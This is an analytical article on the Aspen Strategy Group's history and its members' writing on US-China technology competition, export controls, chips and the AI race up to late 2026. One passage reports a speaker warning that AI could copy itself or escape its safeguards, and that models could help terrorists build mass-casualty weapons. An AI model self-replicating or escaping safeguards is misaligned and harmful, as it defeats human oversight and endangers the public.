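# The Aspen Strategy Group on US-China Strategic and Technology Competition

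## What the Aspen Strategy Group is and what its publications can show

The Aspen Strategy Group (ASG) is a programme of the Aspen Institute, an American non-profit. It brings together current and former officials, scholars, journalists and business executives to discuss US foreign policy. It began in the Cold War as a forum on nuclear weapons. Since 2018 one of its main themes has been rivalry between the United States and China, including over semiconductors, artificial intelligence (AI) and other advanced technology. Several of its members have held the posts that set US policy towards China, so its books, essays and public panels record how one influential part of Washington has argued about the subject. Some of that writing describes AI development as a race between the two countries that one side must win. People who want Washington and Beijing to cooperate on AI safety object to that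 framing.

### Origins, leaders and members

The Aspen Strategy Group traces its history to 1971, when Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, began an annual meeting on arms control at the Aspen Institute. Its present form resulted from a loss of funding. Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist who helped to found the group, recalls in *The Origins and Culture of the Aspen Strategy Group* (2022) that the Ford and Rockefeller foundations decided to stop funding Doty's arms-control programme, and that in August 1983 Doty and the institute's president asked him to rescue it. A Rockefeller officer indicated that the foundation might consider support if the group became less academic, more bipartisan and more concerned with policy. Nye and his colleagues therefore looked for two co-chairs with clear party identities whom the other party respected. They found Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser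 to the Republican President Gerald Ford, and William Perry, a senior Pentagon official under the Democrat Jimmy Carter.

The group first met in August 1984 to argue about missile silos and President Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. The participants included Condoleezza Rice, then a young specialist on the Soviet Union and later secretary of state. Nye writes that the founders chose members of Congress by the same test they used for the co-chairs and avoided partisan "bomb-throwers". This rule affects how much one can infer when the group's Republicans and Democrats agree about China, because it selected people partly for their standing with the other party.

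Nye and Rice were co-chairs when the group began to focus on China, and Nicholas Burns, a career diplomat, ran it. Burns left to serve as US ambassador to China from 2022 to 2025. Nye died in May 2025. Rice and Burns are now the co-chairs, and Anja Manuel, a former State Department official, is executive director.

The Aspen Strategy Group's July 2026 member list includes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser when the United States imposed its main chip controls, and Kurt Campbell, deputy secretary of state under Biden. It also includes former defence secretaries Robert Gates, Mark Esper and William Perry, who co-founded the group; former CIA directors William Burns and David Petraeus; and David Sanger of *The New York Times*. Sitting senators from both parties were members in 2019 and 2020.

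### The workshop, the forum and the talks with China

The group's main activity is the Summer Workshop, a private meeting of about three days on one theme. The fifty to seventy attendees are members, invited experts and, in some years, serving officials. The discussions are off the record under the Chatham House rule, which lets journalists use what they hear but not name the speaker without permission. Nye thought the most important result of these meetings was that participants listened to each other away from Washington, and he counted it a success when a member announced a change of mind. Outsiders cannot observe those exchanges and can only read what participants write afterwards.

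Six Aspen Strategy Group workshops since 2018 have dealt directly with China or technology. The themes below come from the group's own event pages, from *ASG Summer Workshop 2018* to *ASG Summer Workshop 2025*.

| Workshop | Theme | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Emerging technology and national security | Book of commissioned papers |
| August 2019 | US-China relations | Book of commissioned papers |
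| July–August 2020 | Divisions at home, China, the world economy, priorities for 2021 | Book of 24 papers |
| July 2023 | Rapid technological change and defence strategy | Essay collection |
| July 2024 | AI and national security | Essay collection |
| July 2025 | US-China competition | Essay collection |

The Aspen Strategy Group also discussed China in the years between. Its *Summer Workshop* page gives the 2022 theme as a rules-based order and how to counter Russia and China. The 2026 workshop dealt with the Western Hemisphere instead, and the group published the resulting essays as *The Future of the Americas*.

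The Aspen Security Forum is a separate, public event. The ASG presents it each summer, usually in the same Colorado town and around the same time as the workshop, and adds a one-day edition in Washington in December. The Aspen Strategy Group's *Aspen Security Forum* page dates the conference to 2010 and has videos and transcripts of its sessions. Speakers include foreign officials and others from outside the group.

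The ASG has also held a Track II dialogue (policy talks between non-officials of two countries, often with their governments' knowledge) with the Party School of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party, which trains senior officials. According to the Aspen Strategy Group's *The U.S.-China Track II Dialogue*, the talks began in June 2013 with the "explicit endorsement of President Xi Jinping". The first round took place in Washington, less than a week after Xi met President Obama in California. The Aspen Institute's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2013* (2013) lists Syria, Iran, North Korea and cybersecurity among the topics. A second round, in Beijing in December 2014, covered much the same ground. The third was held in San Francisco in November 2023, almost nine years later.

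Nye and Manuel led the American delegation to the fourth round, held in Beijing in April 2024, which is the latest the ASG lists. The Aspen Institute's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2024* (2024) includes emerging technologies among the concerns the delegations discussed, along with trade, the Indo-Pacific and nuclear policy. Its examples of possible cooperation are fentanyl, climate change and people-to-people exchanges. AI safety is not among them, but the list is only illustrative, so the subject may have come up. The Americans also met a Chinese vice foreign minister and the head of the Communist Party's international department.

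These public summaries give dates, topics and the make-up of the delegations, but not what anyone argued or whether anyone changed position. They show that the group that held a workshop called "Maintaining America's Edge" also ran talks whose stated aim was to resolve conflicts by dialogue "rather than containment and confrontation".

### Technology controls, 2018 to 2026

The policy changed over the years that the workshops discussed it. Its main instrument is the export control, a government rule that requires a licence for selling certain goods or technology abroad, or forbids the sale. On August 13, 2018, six days after that year's workshop closed, President Trump signed two laws as parts of the annual defence bill. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act widened the government's power to review foreign investment in American companies, and the Export Control Reform Act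 gave export controls a permanent legal basis. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which American exports need a licence. In October 2022 the department restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Policy has not moved in one direction since. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group recounts in *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), a collection from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), that in 2025 tariffs rose high enough to make trade prohibitive and sweeping export controls threatened global supply chains. The two governments then settled into what Hsiao calls a "tactical truce". In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip but not its newest,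 to approved Chinese customers.

The latest American rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, addresses a gap in earlier controls. A Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where the Commerce Department sees a risk of diversion, although qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt.

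China has begun to write similar controls. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported in "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (October 2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk added in "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" (October 2026) that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The ASG's earlier books therefore describe a period when the United States did most of the restricting, and their claims are best read as applying to that period.

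### What each kind of source can establish

The Aspen Strategy Group's two most recent collections on these subjects, *Intelligent Defense* (2024) and *Meeting China Anew* (2025), both carry a notice at the end that "all authors' opinions are their own" and that the compilation does not reflect the views of all participants, the group or the institute. One therefore cannot attribute an essay's conclusion to the group. The same caution applies to the earlier books, since individual authors sign their chapters and some of them disagree.

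A signed chapter is still good evidence about its author, and somewhat better evidence if it was challenged and edited before publication. Bitounis and Price (2019), in *Technology and National Security*, the book of the 2018 workshop, thank the contributors for bringing their papers to Aspen and putting them through that process. The later collections mix original papers with articles that members published elsewhere. Of the eleven pieces that follow the introduction to *Meeting China Anew*, six are credited to other publishers, among them *Foreign Affairs*, *TIME* and *The Washington Post*. Those six had other editors and intended readers, and their inclusion shows what the ASG's leaders thought worth collecting after the meeting.

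The prefaces are the closest thing to a record of the group's discussions. In Bitounis and Price (2020), *The Struggle for Power*, the book of the 2019 workshop, Burns roughly indicates how widely views were shared. He writes that "our group was divided" over whether its analysis of the Chinese challenge was correct. He also reports that a majority of the leaders "from whom we heard at our conference" rejected decoupling, which means deliberately cutting most trade, investment and technology ties between the two economies. These statements are evidence of opinion in the group that a single chapter could not provide, but they are one organiser's summary of a private conversation, with no vote or transcript that a reader could check. Burns also mixes reporting with advocacy. He writes that Silicon Valley companies "must also agree" to work more closely with the government, but he does not attribute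 this view to any participants, so it is safest to read it as his own.

The group can agree on a common text. After the 2020 workshop, participants released a joint statement calling for a renewal of America's national service programmes, according to the Aspen Strategy Group's *ASG Summer Workshop 2020* (2020). China was one of the four subjects on that year's agenda, but the statement was not about it. No joint statement appears in the group's accounts of its other China and technology workshops.

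Anyone can check who said what at the Aspen Security Forum, but a serving official on stage is presenting a government's policy, and an executive may be presenting a company's. An invitation to speak is not an ASG endorsement. The choice of workshop themes and the wording of the questions show what the group's leaders thought urgent. In the introduction to the 2024 collection, Manuel asked how the United States could use AI to advance its interests and, with allies, reduce the risks, against a "sobering backdrop of competition with China, Russia, Iran, and others". Essays written to that question will tend to treat China primarily as a competitor, whatever they conclude.

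Some of the Aspen Strategy Group's supporters have links to authors in its books. Those thanked in the 2019 book include McKinsey & Company, the JPMorgan Chase Institute, the Markle and Stanton foundations and the Pritzker family's foundation. The 2020 book adds The Asia Group Foundation. Diana Farrell wrote a chapter of the 2019 book while she ran the JPMorgan Chase Institute, and Campbell wrote one for the 2020 book while he was chairman of The Asia Group, a consultancy. The group's supporter list of July 2026 includes Bank of America, Chevron, McKinsey, the Rockefeller Foundation and MITRE, a non-profit research contractor to the US government. An earlier list, the Aspen Institute's *Aspen Strategy Group Supporters*, also named the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

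Several leading figures also work in business. Rice and Manuel are partners in Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, a consultancy, and Burns has a post at another, The Cohen Group. Christian Brose, a member, is president of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Kent Walker, who contributed to the 2024 and 2025 collections, is a senior executive at Google. His second essay urges faster diffusion of AI, meaning its spread into everyday use, and Google sells AI products. These ties show where an author's professional interest and policy advice coincide, but they don't show that an employer or donor shaped an argument.

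The Aspen Institute's *Statement of Standards* (2015, revised 2021) bars funders from dictating or vetoing the content of events or the choice of participants. The Aspen Strategy Group's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff to disclose conflicts and withdraw from the decisions concerned. One of its examples is a staff member whose consulting client might become a sponsor. The policy defines staff as the executive director, director, deputy director and other employees. It does not mention members or outside authors, so readers have to look up the employers of most people who write the books and essays.

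## The commissioned books of 2018 to 2020

The books from the 2018 and 2019 workshops both assume that the United States must organise itself to stay ahead of China in technology, but their contributors disagree about how much to rely on holding China back and how much on improving American research, industry and alliances. In the introduction to *Technology and National Security*, edited by Bitounis and Price, Nye, Rice and Burns mostly emphasise improvement at home. They want to revive the "innovation triangle" of government, universities and private companies, and they complain that science and technology research gets less than 1% of the military budget. They write that Washington needs a long-term plan for AI to answer China's stated aim of leading the field. They also advise the government to presume that any technology it develops will eventually reach weaker states, non-state groups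 and even individuals. If they are right, a country that develops a technology first will control it only for a time.

The 2019 workshop had a more combative title, "The Battle for Primacy". James Steinberg, a former deputy secretary of state, questioned it in the opening lecture, which Bitounis and Price published in *The Struggle for Power*. Steinberg said that if conflict between a rising and an established power is unavoidable, policymakers can only ask how to win. He doubted that it is unavoidable, but accepted that doubters carry "a heavy burden" to show that an alternative ever existed.

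Burns's preface to the same book divides the rivalry into four contests: economic power and trade, military power in the Indo-Pacific, military technology, and ideas about government. The race framing is plainest in the passage on military technology, where Burns writes that if either country can "race ahead" in AI, quantum computing or biotechnology, the early advantage could decide the balance of power between them and worldwide. In the same passage, he notes that Congress and the Trump administration had tightened investment and export rules, then reports that the majority rejected decoupling.

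The group was divided over what China wanted. Some participants saw a power play by Xi Jinping that called for a harder American response. Others thought China still benefited from the American-led order, and that treating it as an enemy could make it one. Burns proposed competing where necessary and cooperating where possible, a formula both camps could accept. He suggested cooperation on climate change, piracy, organised crime and pandemics, and also called for hotlines and regular talks between the two militaries. The preface mentions AI only as an area of competition.

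### Contest, compete and collaborate

The most detailed technology plan in the book is by Anja Manuel, then the ASG's director, and Pavneet Singh, a former White House official, with Thompson Paine, an executive at the payments company Stripe. They start from the claim that China systematically extracts technology from the West, through legal methods such as buying into American companies and mining open-source databases, and through theft and espionage. They cite an estimate that economic espionage costs American companies $180 billion to $540 billion a year, and concede in a note that the figure has critics.

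They foresee four harms if the United States does nothing. The country would lose economic growth. The Chinese military would gain "direct, seamless access" to advanced technology through military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces. Other authoritarian governments would copy China's AI-based surveillance. Without agreed standards, a small digital conflict could grow into an armed one.

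The three authors identify AI, semiconductors and fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks as critical sectors. They compare AI to electricity because it could change so many industries, and they write that Beijing keeps its leading AI companies from competing with one another while requiring them to share their advances with the state. Semiconductors matter because everything digital depends on them, and the United States was ahead in that sector. They judge China to be several years ahead in deploying 5G. Huawei was selling equipment as good as that of its European rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, for 35% less.

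Manuel, Singh and Paine use "contest" to mean defensive measures. They want a standing panel of scientists and business people to define which technologies need protection, since the 2018 investment law contains only a vague list. They would punish particular companies or sectors for espionage, forced technology transfer or helping to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. They base their case for restraint on Huawei, whose place on the Entity List cut it off from Intel's chips, Google's Android operating system and the American 5G market. They call the 5G restriction a legitimate concern, but say that cutting off chips and phone software arguably did nothing for national security and hurt the American sellers.

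Most of the plan falls under "Compete". Abroad, the plan would create a "Tech 10" made up of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Its members would coordinate export controls and investment rules, pool research and begin to define norms for the safe use of AI. At home, the plan would raise federal spending on research and development to at least 1% of GDP, or about $200 billion a year, after a fall from almost 2% in 1964 to 0.7%. It would also create a public fund to match private investment in neglected sectors such as semiconductors and 5G. The United States would admit more skilled immigrants and keep its universities and technology jobs open to Chinese students, most of whom want to stay, according to the plan. Only a narrow list of research topics would be closed to students from "countries of concern".

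"Collaborate" is the shortest part. The authors welcome Chinese investment that passes security review, joint work on problems such as climate change and nuclear proliferation, and trade in technologies they consider non-critical. Their example is solar panels, which Chinese factories had made cheaper for American buyers. They assign norms for safe AI to the Tech 10, which excludes China, and do not discuss whether such norms would work without the other leading AI power.

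### Deutch on what drives Chinese innovation

In the 2019 book, John Deutch, an MIT chemist and former director of central intelligence, asks how far China would have advanced without stealing anything, a question Manuel and her co-authors mostly pass over. Deutch accepts that the record of theft is extensive but objects to the assumption that theft has been decisive. He calls Chinese progress the "inevitable result" of economic growth and a maturing scientific base. If he is right, tighter security would slow China less than supporters of such measures expect.

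To see whether innovation was driving Chinese growth, Deutch uses total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that remains after subtracting the contribution of measured inputs. In his version:

ΔA/A = ΔQ/Q − α(ΔK/K) − β(ΔL/L) − γ(ΔR/R)

Here Q is output, K is capital, L is hours worked and R is the stock of knowledge from research. The Greek letters weight each input's contribution, and A is the productivity left over. China's productivity on this measure was well below America's, which suggests that investment in capital had driven most of China's growth. But China's productivity was rising faster, which Deutch takes as a reason for concern, though he admits that he finds most studies of this kind unconvincing. He points out that the measure would miss a real innovation such as streaming a film instead of renting a disc.

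Deutch recommends "targeted protectionist measures" that would last until the two governments agreed on market access, investment and technology transfer. In a defined set of advanced technologies, Chinese investors would have to register every investment and could not own an American company outright. A company with a Chinese majority owner would need an independent board to report any technology sent abroad. Deutch justifies these controls by arguing that China's progress depends "to a significant degree" on illicit transfer, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the progress was inevitable. Both claims can be true only if theft speeds up the progress but does not determine whether it happens, and Deutch does not estimate how much faster theft makes it.

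Both chapters favour open universities but differ on sensitive research. Deutch opposes the kind of restriction on foreign graduate students that Manuel, Singh and Paine would allow. He thinks government agencies would misjudge the costs, universities would administer the rules badly, and American industry would lose people it needs. He has direct experience of the issue and a stake in it, because the Energy Department had asked MIT to keep foreign graduate students off a grant to its plasma and fusion centre.

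Deutch considers better American innovation, especially in manufacturing, the only effective long-term answer. He expected China to keep its advantage in manufacturing and supply chains, and America its advantage in new technology. His example was solar power, where Chinese panel makers relied on American production equipment, and he expected this division of labour to last for at least a decade or so. But the International Energy Agency reported in 2022 that the world's ten leading suppliers of solar manufacturing equipment were all in China. In Deutch's own example, China's strength in manufacturing had spread to production equipment within about four years, though one industry cannot settle the matter for AI or chips.

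### Why allies resisted the campaign against Huawei

Every plan in these books relies on allies, and the dispute over 5G was the first large test of whether they would follow the United States. In his chapter of the 2020 book, David Sanger of *The New York Times* describes how Secretary of State Mike Pompeo toured Europe in February 2019 with an ultimatum: countries that let Chinese companies build their networks might lose access to American intelligence, and perhaps American bases. Officials then gave briefings on the danger that Beijing could spy through Huawei's equipment or switch off a country's network in wartime.

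By July only Australia had formally announced a ban on Huawei. By October Huawei had announced sixty 5G contracts, just over half of them with European carriers, though most were for towers and radio parts rather than the more sensitive core of the network. Sanger attributes the resistance partly to weak evidence, since the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's systems to look for secret ties to the Chinese state and found little. Allies also had to weigh a hypothetical risk against low prices and likely Chinese retaliation. A German official asked how a ban would affect sales of five million cars a year in China.

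Sanger draws four lessons:

- **Offer allies an alternative.** Governments resent threats, so the United States should help to build a Western supplier that can match Huawei on price and reach, perhaps by combining Nokia and Ericsson.
- **Assume that networks are unsafe.** China stole plans for the F-35 fighter and the personal files of 22 million Americans without any help from 5G. Stronger encryption would protect data on any network, including those that Washington cannot control.
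- **Keep security out of trade bargaining.** President Trump hinted that he might intervene in the criminal case against Huawei's chief financial officer in return for trade concessions. This supported Beijing's claim that the case was political.
- **Take part in setting technical standards.** Chinese engineers were attending the dull meetings that decide how devices connect, and the country that sets the standards gains commercially and in intelligence.

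Later events only partly support the first lesson. In January 2020 Britain allowed Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks, but in July it ordered the removal of the company's equipment by 2027. The government said new American export rules had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, which would make its future equipment harder to trust. Britain therefore changed its decision because of a broad control on Huawei's chip supply, the kind of measure that Manuel, Singh and Paine had criticised, and not because of threats or a cheaper Western supplier.

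Two other chapters explain why much of Asia would avoid a simple choice between the United States and China. Shivshankar Menon, a former Indian national security adviser, writes in the 2020 book that China's neighbours hedge, balance against it and go along with it "all at the same time". India had moved closer to the United States on defence, yet three-quarters of its private telecoms companies used Huawei equipment. Menon argues that removing that equipment from government networks would achieve little because those networks would still connect to the others. He favours coalitions on particular issues, backed by an economic offer.

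Campbell sorts Asian states by how they respond. Japan, India, Australia and Vietnam resist Chinese pressure while guarding against American unreliability. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brunei bargain with both powers. Most of mainland South-East Asia leans reluctantly towards China, while South Korea and the Philippines follow their own priorities. Campbell writes that most would answer "both" if asked to choose between the United States and China. This complicates the proposed Tech 10, which would include India and South Korea.

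### The Tech 10 and industrial policy in the 2020 workshop

Manuel revised the idea within a year. Her chapter in *Domestic & International (Dis)Order* (Bitounis and King, 2020), the book of the 2020 workshop, changes the Tech 10 from a fixed club into a set of working groups whose members vary by subject, partly because allies "view the China threat differently". A semiconductor group might consist of the United States, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, while one on AI standards might include Britain, Canada, Israel and India. Company heads and academics would join officials in the groups and commit to investments. Public incentives would help bring home advanced chip factories, which cost $10 billion to $20 billion each.

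Governments never formed the Tech 10, but they adopted parts of the plan separately. In 2022 Congress approved subsidies for building chip factories in the United States. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands, two of the countries in Manuel's semiconductor group, restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment after American pressure. The smaller group proved more realistic than the Tech 10, and it worked on export controls sooner than on shared research.

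Tom Pritzker, the executive chairman of Hyatt Hotels, makes the broader case for an "alliance-based industrial policy". He argues that in some technologies the first company to reach a large scale may take the whole market, so China can profit from a strategy that wastes money at the start. He wants Washington to choose priority sectors and fund their research and infrastructure, but to leave the choice of companies to the market. The 2022 subsidies went beyond this, because officials had to decide which chipmakers received grants.

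In the same volume, Campbell proposes to "selectively decouple" from China by disengaging in sensitive technologies essential to national security and keeping ordinary trade and investment in the rest. This is compatible with the majority's rejection of a general break a year earlier. The proposal leaves open which technologies count as sensitive, and almost any computer chip has both civilian and military uses. Menon, writing after Indian and Chinese soldiers had died in a border clash in June 2020, expected decoupling between China and the United States to stay limited to the internet, high technology and some finance. By then India had banned some Chinese apps and tightened scrutiny of Chinese investment, and Chinese troops had done more than the campaign over Huawei to move the country closer to the United States.

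The contributors still disagreed about the purpose of the competition. Nye called the relationship a "cooperative rivalry" and wanted regular consultation with Beijing. Robert Blackwill, a former ambassador to India, expected no grand bargain and no "accepted rules of the road", because the two countries' interests and values were too far apart. But he recommended long, private, high-level talks modeled on Henry Kissinger's with Zhou Enlai in 1971, since he thought the alternative might be war.

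### The chip target and the controls of 2022

Manuel, Singh and Paine write that China made only about 3% of the world's semiconductors and aimed by 2025 to make 70% of those it needed. The first figure is a share of the world market and the second is a share of Chinese demand, so they are not directly comparable. By their account, China needed half the world's chips, so a 3% world share would cover at most 6% of Chinese demand, and meeting the target would have taken about 35% of world output. According to the chapter's notes, the 3% counts only Chinese companies, and the share rises to 16% when the output of foreign companies' factories in China is included.

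China did not reach 70%. IC Insights, the market-research firm that was the source of the chapter's 3% figure, estimated in 2022 that factories in China had supplied 16.7% of the chips the country bought in 2021, measured by value. Chinese-owned companies supplied only 6.6%. The firm expected the larger figure to reach 21.2% in 2026, a year after the deadline. That is only a forecast, and the share would be higher if it included chips designed by Chinese companies but made abroad, though not high enough to meet the target. The gap was already wide before the export controls of October 2022, so they cannot be the main reason China fell short. The target was a poor guide to how soon China would catch up, but the chapter's wider point, that Beijing was investing heavily to reduce its dependence, was correct.

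In their chapter, Manuel, Singh and Paine recommended controls that would penalise particular companies or sectors for what they had done. The 2022 rules aimed instead to limit China's capabilities. They applied to the whole country and defined the restricted AI chips by technical performance, whatever the buyer's record. They also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

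The chapter itself contains an argument for that change. If military-civil fusion gives the Chinese army seamless access to whatever Chinese companies buy, a list of offenders will miss the next buyer, and only a rule covering the whole country can prevent that. The chapter describes the problem this way but proposes a remedy that fits it poorly. Its objection that broad controls cost American companies sales still holds, but lost sales don't show whether the controls work.

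### Authors who took office in 2021

Several contributors joined the Biden administration in 2021. From the 2020 book, Campbell became White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, Kathleen Hicks deputy secretary of defence, and Ely Ratner the Pentagon's assistant secretary for the Indo-Pacific. Mira Rapp-Hooper went to the State Department's policy planning staff, and Elizabeth Economy advised the commerce secretary on China. From the 2019 book, Jason Matheny took a White House post on technology and national security, and Laura Rosenberger became senior director for China on the National Security Council staff.

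Of the chapters, Ratner's seems closest to later policy. He argues that the United States should first stop China from gaining exclusive control over important regions and fields, including technology, and only then seek a stable settlement, because bargaining sooner would mean bargaining from weakness. He therefore treats competition as a condition of cooperation and disagrees with those who want early agreements with Beijing.

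The appointments do not show that the workshops shaped what these officials did. Campbell and Ratner had already published a well-known article in *Foreign Affairs* on how Beijing had defied American expectations in early 2018, more than a year before the China workshop. Both had also served in the Obama administration, Ratner as an adviser to Biden when he was vice president. The ASG invites people with such records, so some of its authors are likely to return to office whenever their party wins. Showing influence would require evidence that an official changed position after a workshop, or that a policy followed a chapter in some detail. The chapter with the most detailed advice on export controls recommended narrow ones, but the Biden administration adopted broad ones, even though it employed many of the book's other contributors.

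## Essay collections and public panels, 2023 to 2026

By the summer of 2023, the ASG's authors and speakers had an actual policy to judge, the American and allied controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Even the sceptics accepted some controls, but the authors and speakers disagreed about how much the United States could achieve by keeping technology from China, and whether it would gain more by spreading its own technology at home and abroad.

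### Alliances, uncertainty and testing

Michael Green (2023), in *Allies and Partners in the Indo-Pacific*, argues that people who write about competition with China neglect how new technology affects America's alliances. Green, who handled Asia policy in George W. Bush's White House, thinks that alignment with Indo-Pacific allies had reached an "unprecedented pitch" but that closer ties also brought complications. One is that longstanding barriers stop allies from sharing technology and defence production with each other. The Tech 10 plan had concentrated on joint rules and pooled research, while Green draws attention to the obstacles created by the allies' existing rules. In August 2024 the State Department removed some of these obstacles by exempting much of the defence trade with Australia and Britain from licensing.

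Green's essay is one of six original essays in the Aspen Strategy Group's *Rapid Technological Change and Its Impact on U.S. National Security Strategy* (2023). The group also listed eight related pieces, including one in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether generative AI might turn out to be "a dud". The papers the group published with partners in 2023 and 2024, on technical talent, deterrence with allies, and competitiveness, express less doubt. The last paper notes that the United States had invested hundreds of billions of dollars to stay ahead in technology, and warns that money will not be enough without a "paradigm shift".

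*The National Insecurity of AI* (Allison 2024) is a rare account of how unsettled the private discussion was at the 2024 workshop. Speakers on the Forum's public stage usually sounded more certain. Graham Allison is the Harvard political scientist who popularised the "Thucydides trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend towards war. After a week at the workshop he had fifty pages of notes and was "still thinking" about what AI meant for American security. He offers six initial points, and he particularly valued the experts who were candid about what they did not know.

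"It's Time for Limited, Mandatory Testing for AI", Manuel's contribution to the 2024 collection, and Yoshua Bengio's essay on artificial general intelligence both call for constraining AI developers, in different ways. Manuel described two dangers at the Aspen Security Forum's *Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era* (2025). A terrorist might build a weapon of mass destruction with expert help from a model, which she compared to September 11. The technology itself might also do harm by copying itself or escaping its safeguards, which she compared to Chernobyl. She praised Britain's AI Safety Institute for testing models before release, but companies submit to those tests voluntarily.

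Anyone who sees AI as a race will ask whether testing would slow American companies down. Manuel told the same audience that China was about to catch up, but she did not discuss this question. Testing need not slow the companies much, since a test before release delays sales more than research.

### Deployment, isolation and supply chains

The 2025 collection focuses more on using technology than on withholding it. Kent Walker of Google called his essay "Don't Just Invent the Future. Deploy It", and on stage that July he argued for wider use of technology in the United States. Americans invented television and the colour printer, but other countries now make them, and in Walker's view those countries learned by doing. He said that 200,000 companies in China were using AI and that about 600 million people there reported using it. He also cited an Australian Strategic Policy Institute count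 in which the United States led in 60 of 64 critical technologies in 2003 and China now leads in 57.

These figures support Walker less than they seem to. The Australian institute ranks countries by their share of highly cited research papers, which measures something close to invention rather than deployment. Walker took his main idea from Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which holds that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies. But Ding had argued in 2023 that China was worse at spreading technology than its research record suggested. If Ding is right, Walker's theory is correct but does not support his worry about China. His conclusion that Americans should use AI more may still be sound, even though Google stands to gain from it.

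The former treasury secretary Lawrence Summers, in *The China Economic Challenge* (2025), is the most sceptical of the authors about isolating China. He makes four observations:

1. **Chinese imports did less damage than most people think.** Once economists count new export jobs and cheaper goods, the effect on total American employment is close to zero. Some regions suffered badly, and Summers blames the lack of wage insurance, retraining and help with moving.
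2. **China may be dangerous because it is fragile.** Births have fallen by about half since 2016, private wealth is leaving the country, and growth in total factor productivity has slowed to nearly nothing. He compares China to the United States of the 1920s, where rapid invention ended in the Great Depression.
3. **Complete independence from Chinese supplies is impossible.** Countries deter nuclear attack without being invulnerable to it, and Summers wants trade to work the same way, with each side able to hurt the other.
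4. **A cornered China would be harder to live with.** He supports controls on the most sensitive technology. But if Washington declares AI the defining technology of the century and then shuts China out of it, Beijing may act out of insecurity, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor.

The second observation updates Deutch's 2019 worry that China's productivity was rising faster than America's. The analogy with Japan is weak, as Summers partly admits, because Japan lost most of its oil in 1941, while the American controls left most chips on sale. His third observation, that mutual dependence restrains both countries, holds only as long as the dependence stays mutual. Manuel said at the 2024 Forum that a Chinese directive, nicknamed "Delete America", required state bodies and some large companies to remove American hardware. If China succeeds, the United States could become the only dependent party.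 Summers sat on OpenAI's board when the essay appeared, which his biographical note omits, but a warning against excluding China has no obvious benefit for OpenAI.

In his essay for the same collection, Leland Miller, who runs the data company China Beige Book, declares that the trade war is dead and a "supply chain war" has begun. He told FreightWaves, in *China expert Miller*, that the contest is now over who controls supply chains and the "choke points" for critical products, rather than over trade as such. The events of 2025 support his view. Beijing required licences for exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and Michael Pillsbury of the Heritage Foundation gave it an "A-plus" for the leverage it gained. Fatih Birol of the International Energy Agency told the 2026 Forum that China has 75% of the world's capacity for refining critical minerals. Miller has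 a commercial interest in this argument, since China Beige Book sells data on the Chinese economy to investors and companies, who need it more when supplies are at risk.

Allison returned in 2025 with twenty questions, which he called "simplistic, inconvenient, and/or heretical". Rice, Burns and Manuel wrote that the meeting's aim was to question "conventional assumptions" about China, and a list of questions suits that aim better than another strategy would have.

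### Who leads in AI

Speakers at the Forum made confident statements about the AI race, and the statements changed quickly.

| Date | Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google | American AI chips are two to three times as powerful as China's, and the gap will grow to five times and then ten |
| July 2025 | Anja Manuel | Chinese language models will reach parity this year |
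| July 2025 | Kent Walker | The countries are "neck and neck", and any American lead is a matter of months |
| December 2025 | Anja Manuel | Models are "basically neck and neck", but the United States has a real lead in the most advanced chips |
| July 2026 | Tarun Chhabra, head of national security policy at Anthropic | American models are six to nine months ahead |

Schmidt's optimism held up least well. He said that only Alibaba and ByteDance were doing significant work on large models in China and that start-ups were struggling. Six months later DeepSeek, which he had not mentioned, released a model that drew worldwide attention, and by July 2025 Manuel counted about fifteen other exceptional Chinese models behind it. Schmidt may still have been right about the hardware. A large gap in chips turned out to be compatible with a small gap in models, which weakens the case for measuring the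 success of export controls by chips alone.

Manuel's forecast of parity was wrong in the other direction, because in December 2026 the strongest public models are still American. The best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Two days after Chhabra spoke, David Zimmermann reported in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot was "quickly catching up" with Anthropic and OpenAI. A later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models on one independent index on December 3, according to Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026). Chhabra's estimate fits this evidence better than the claims of parity do. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so comparing public models may understate their lead.

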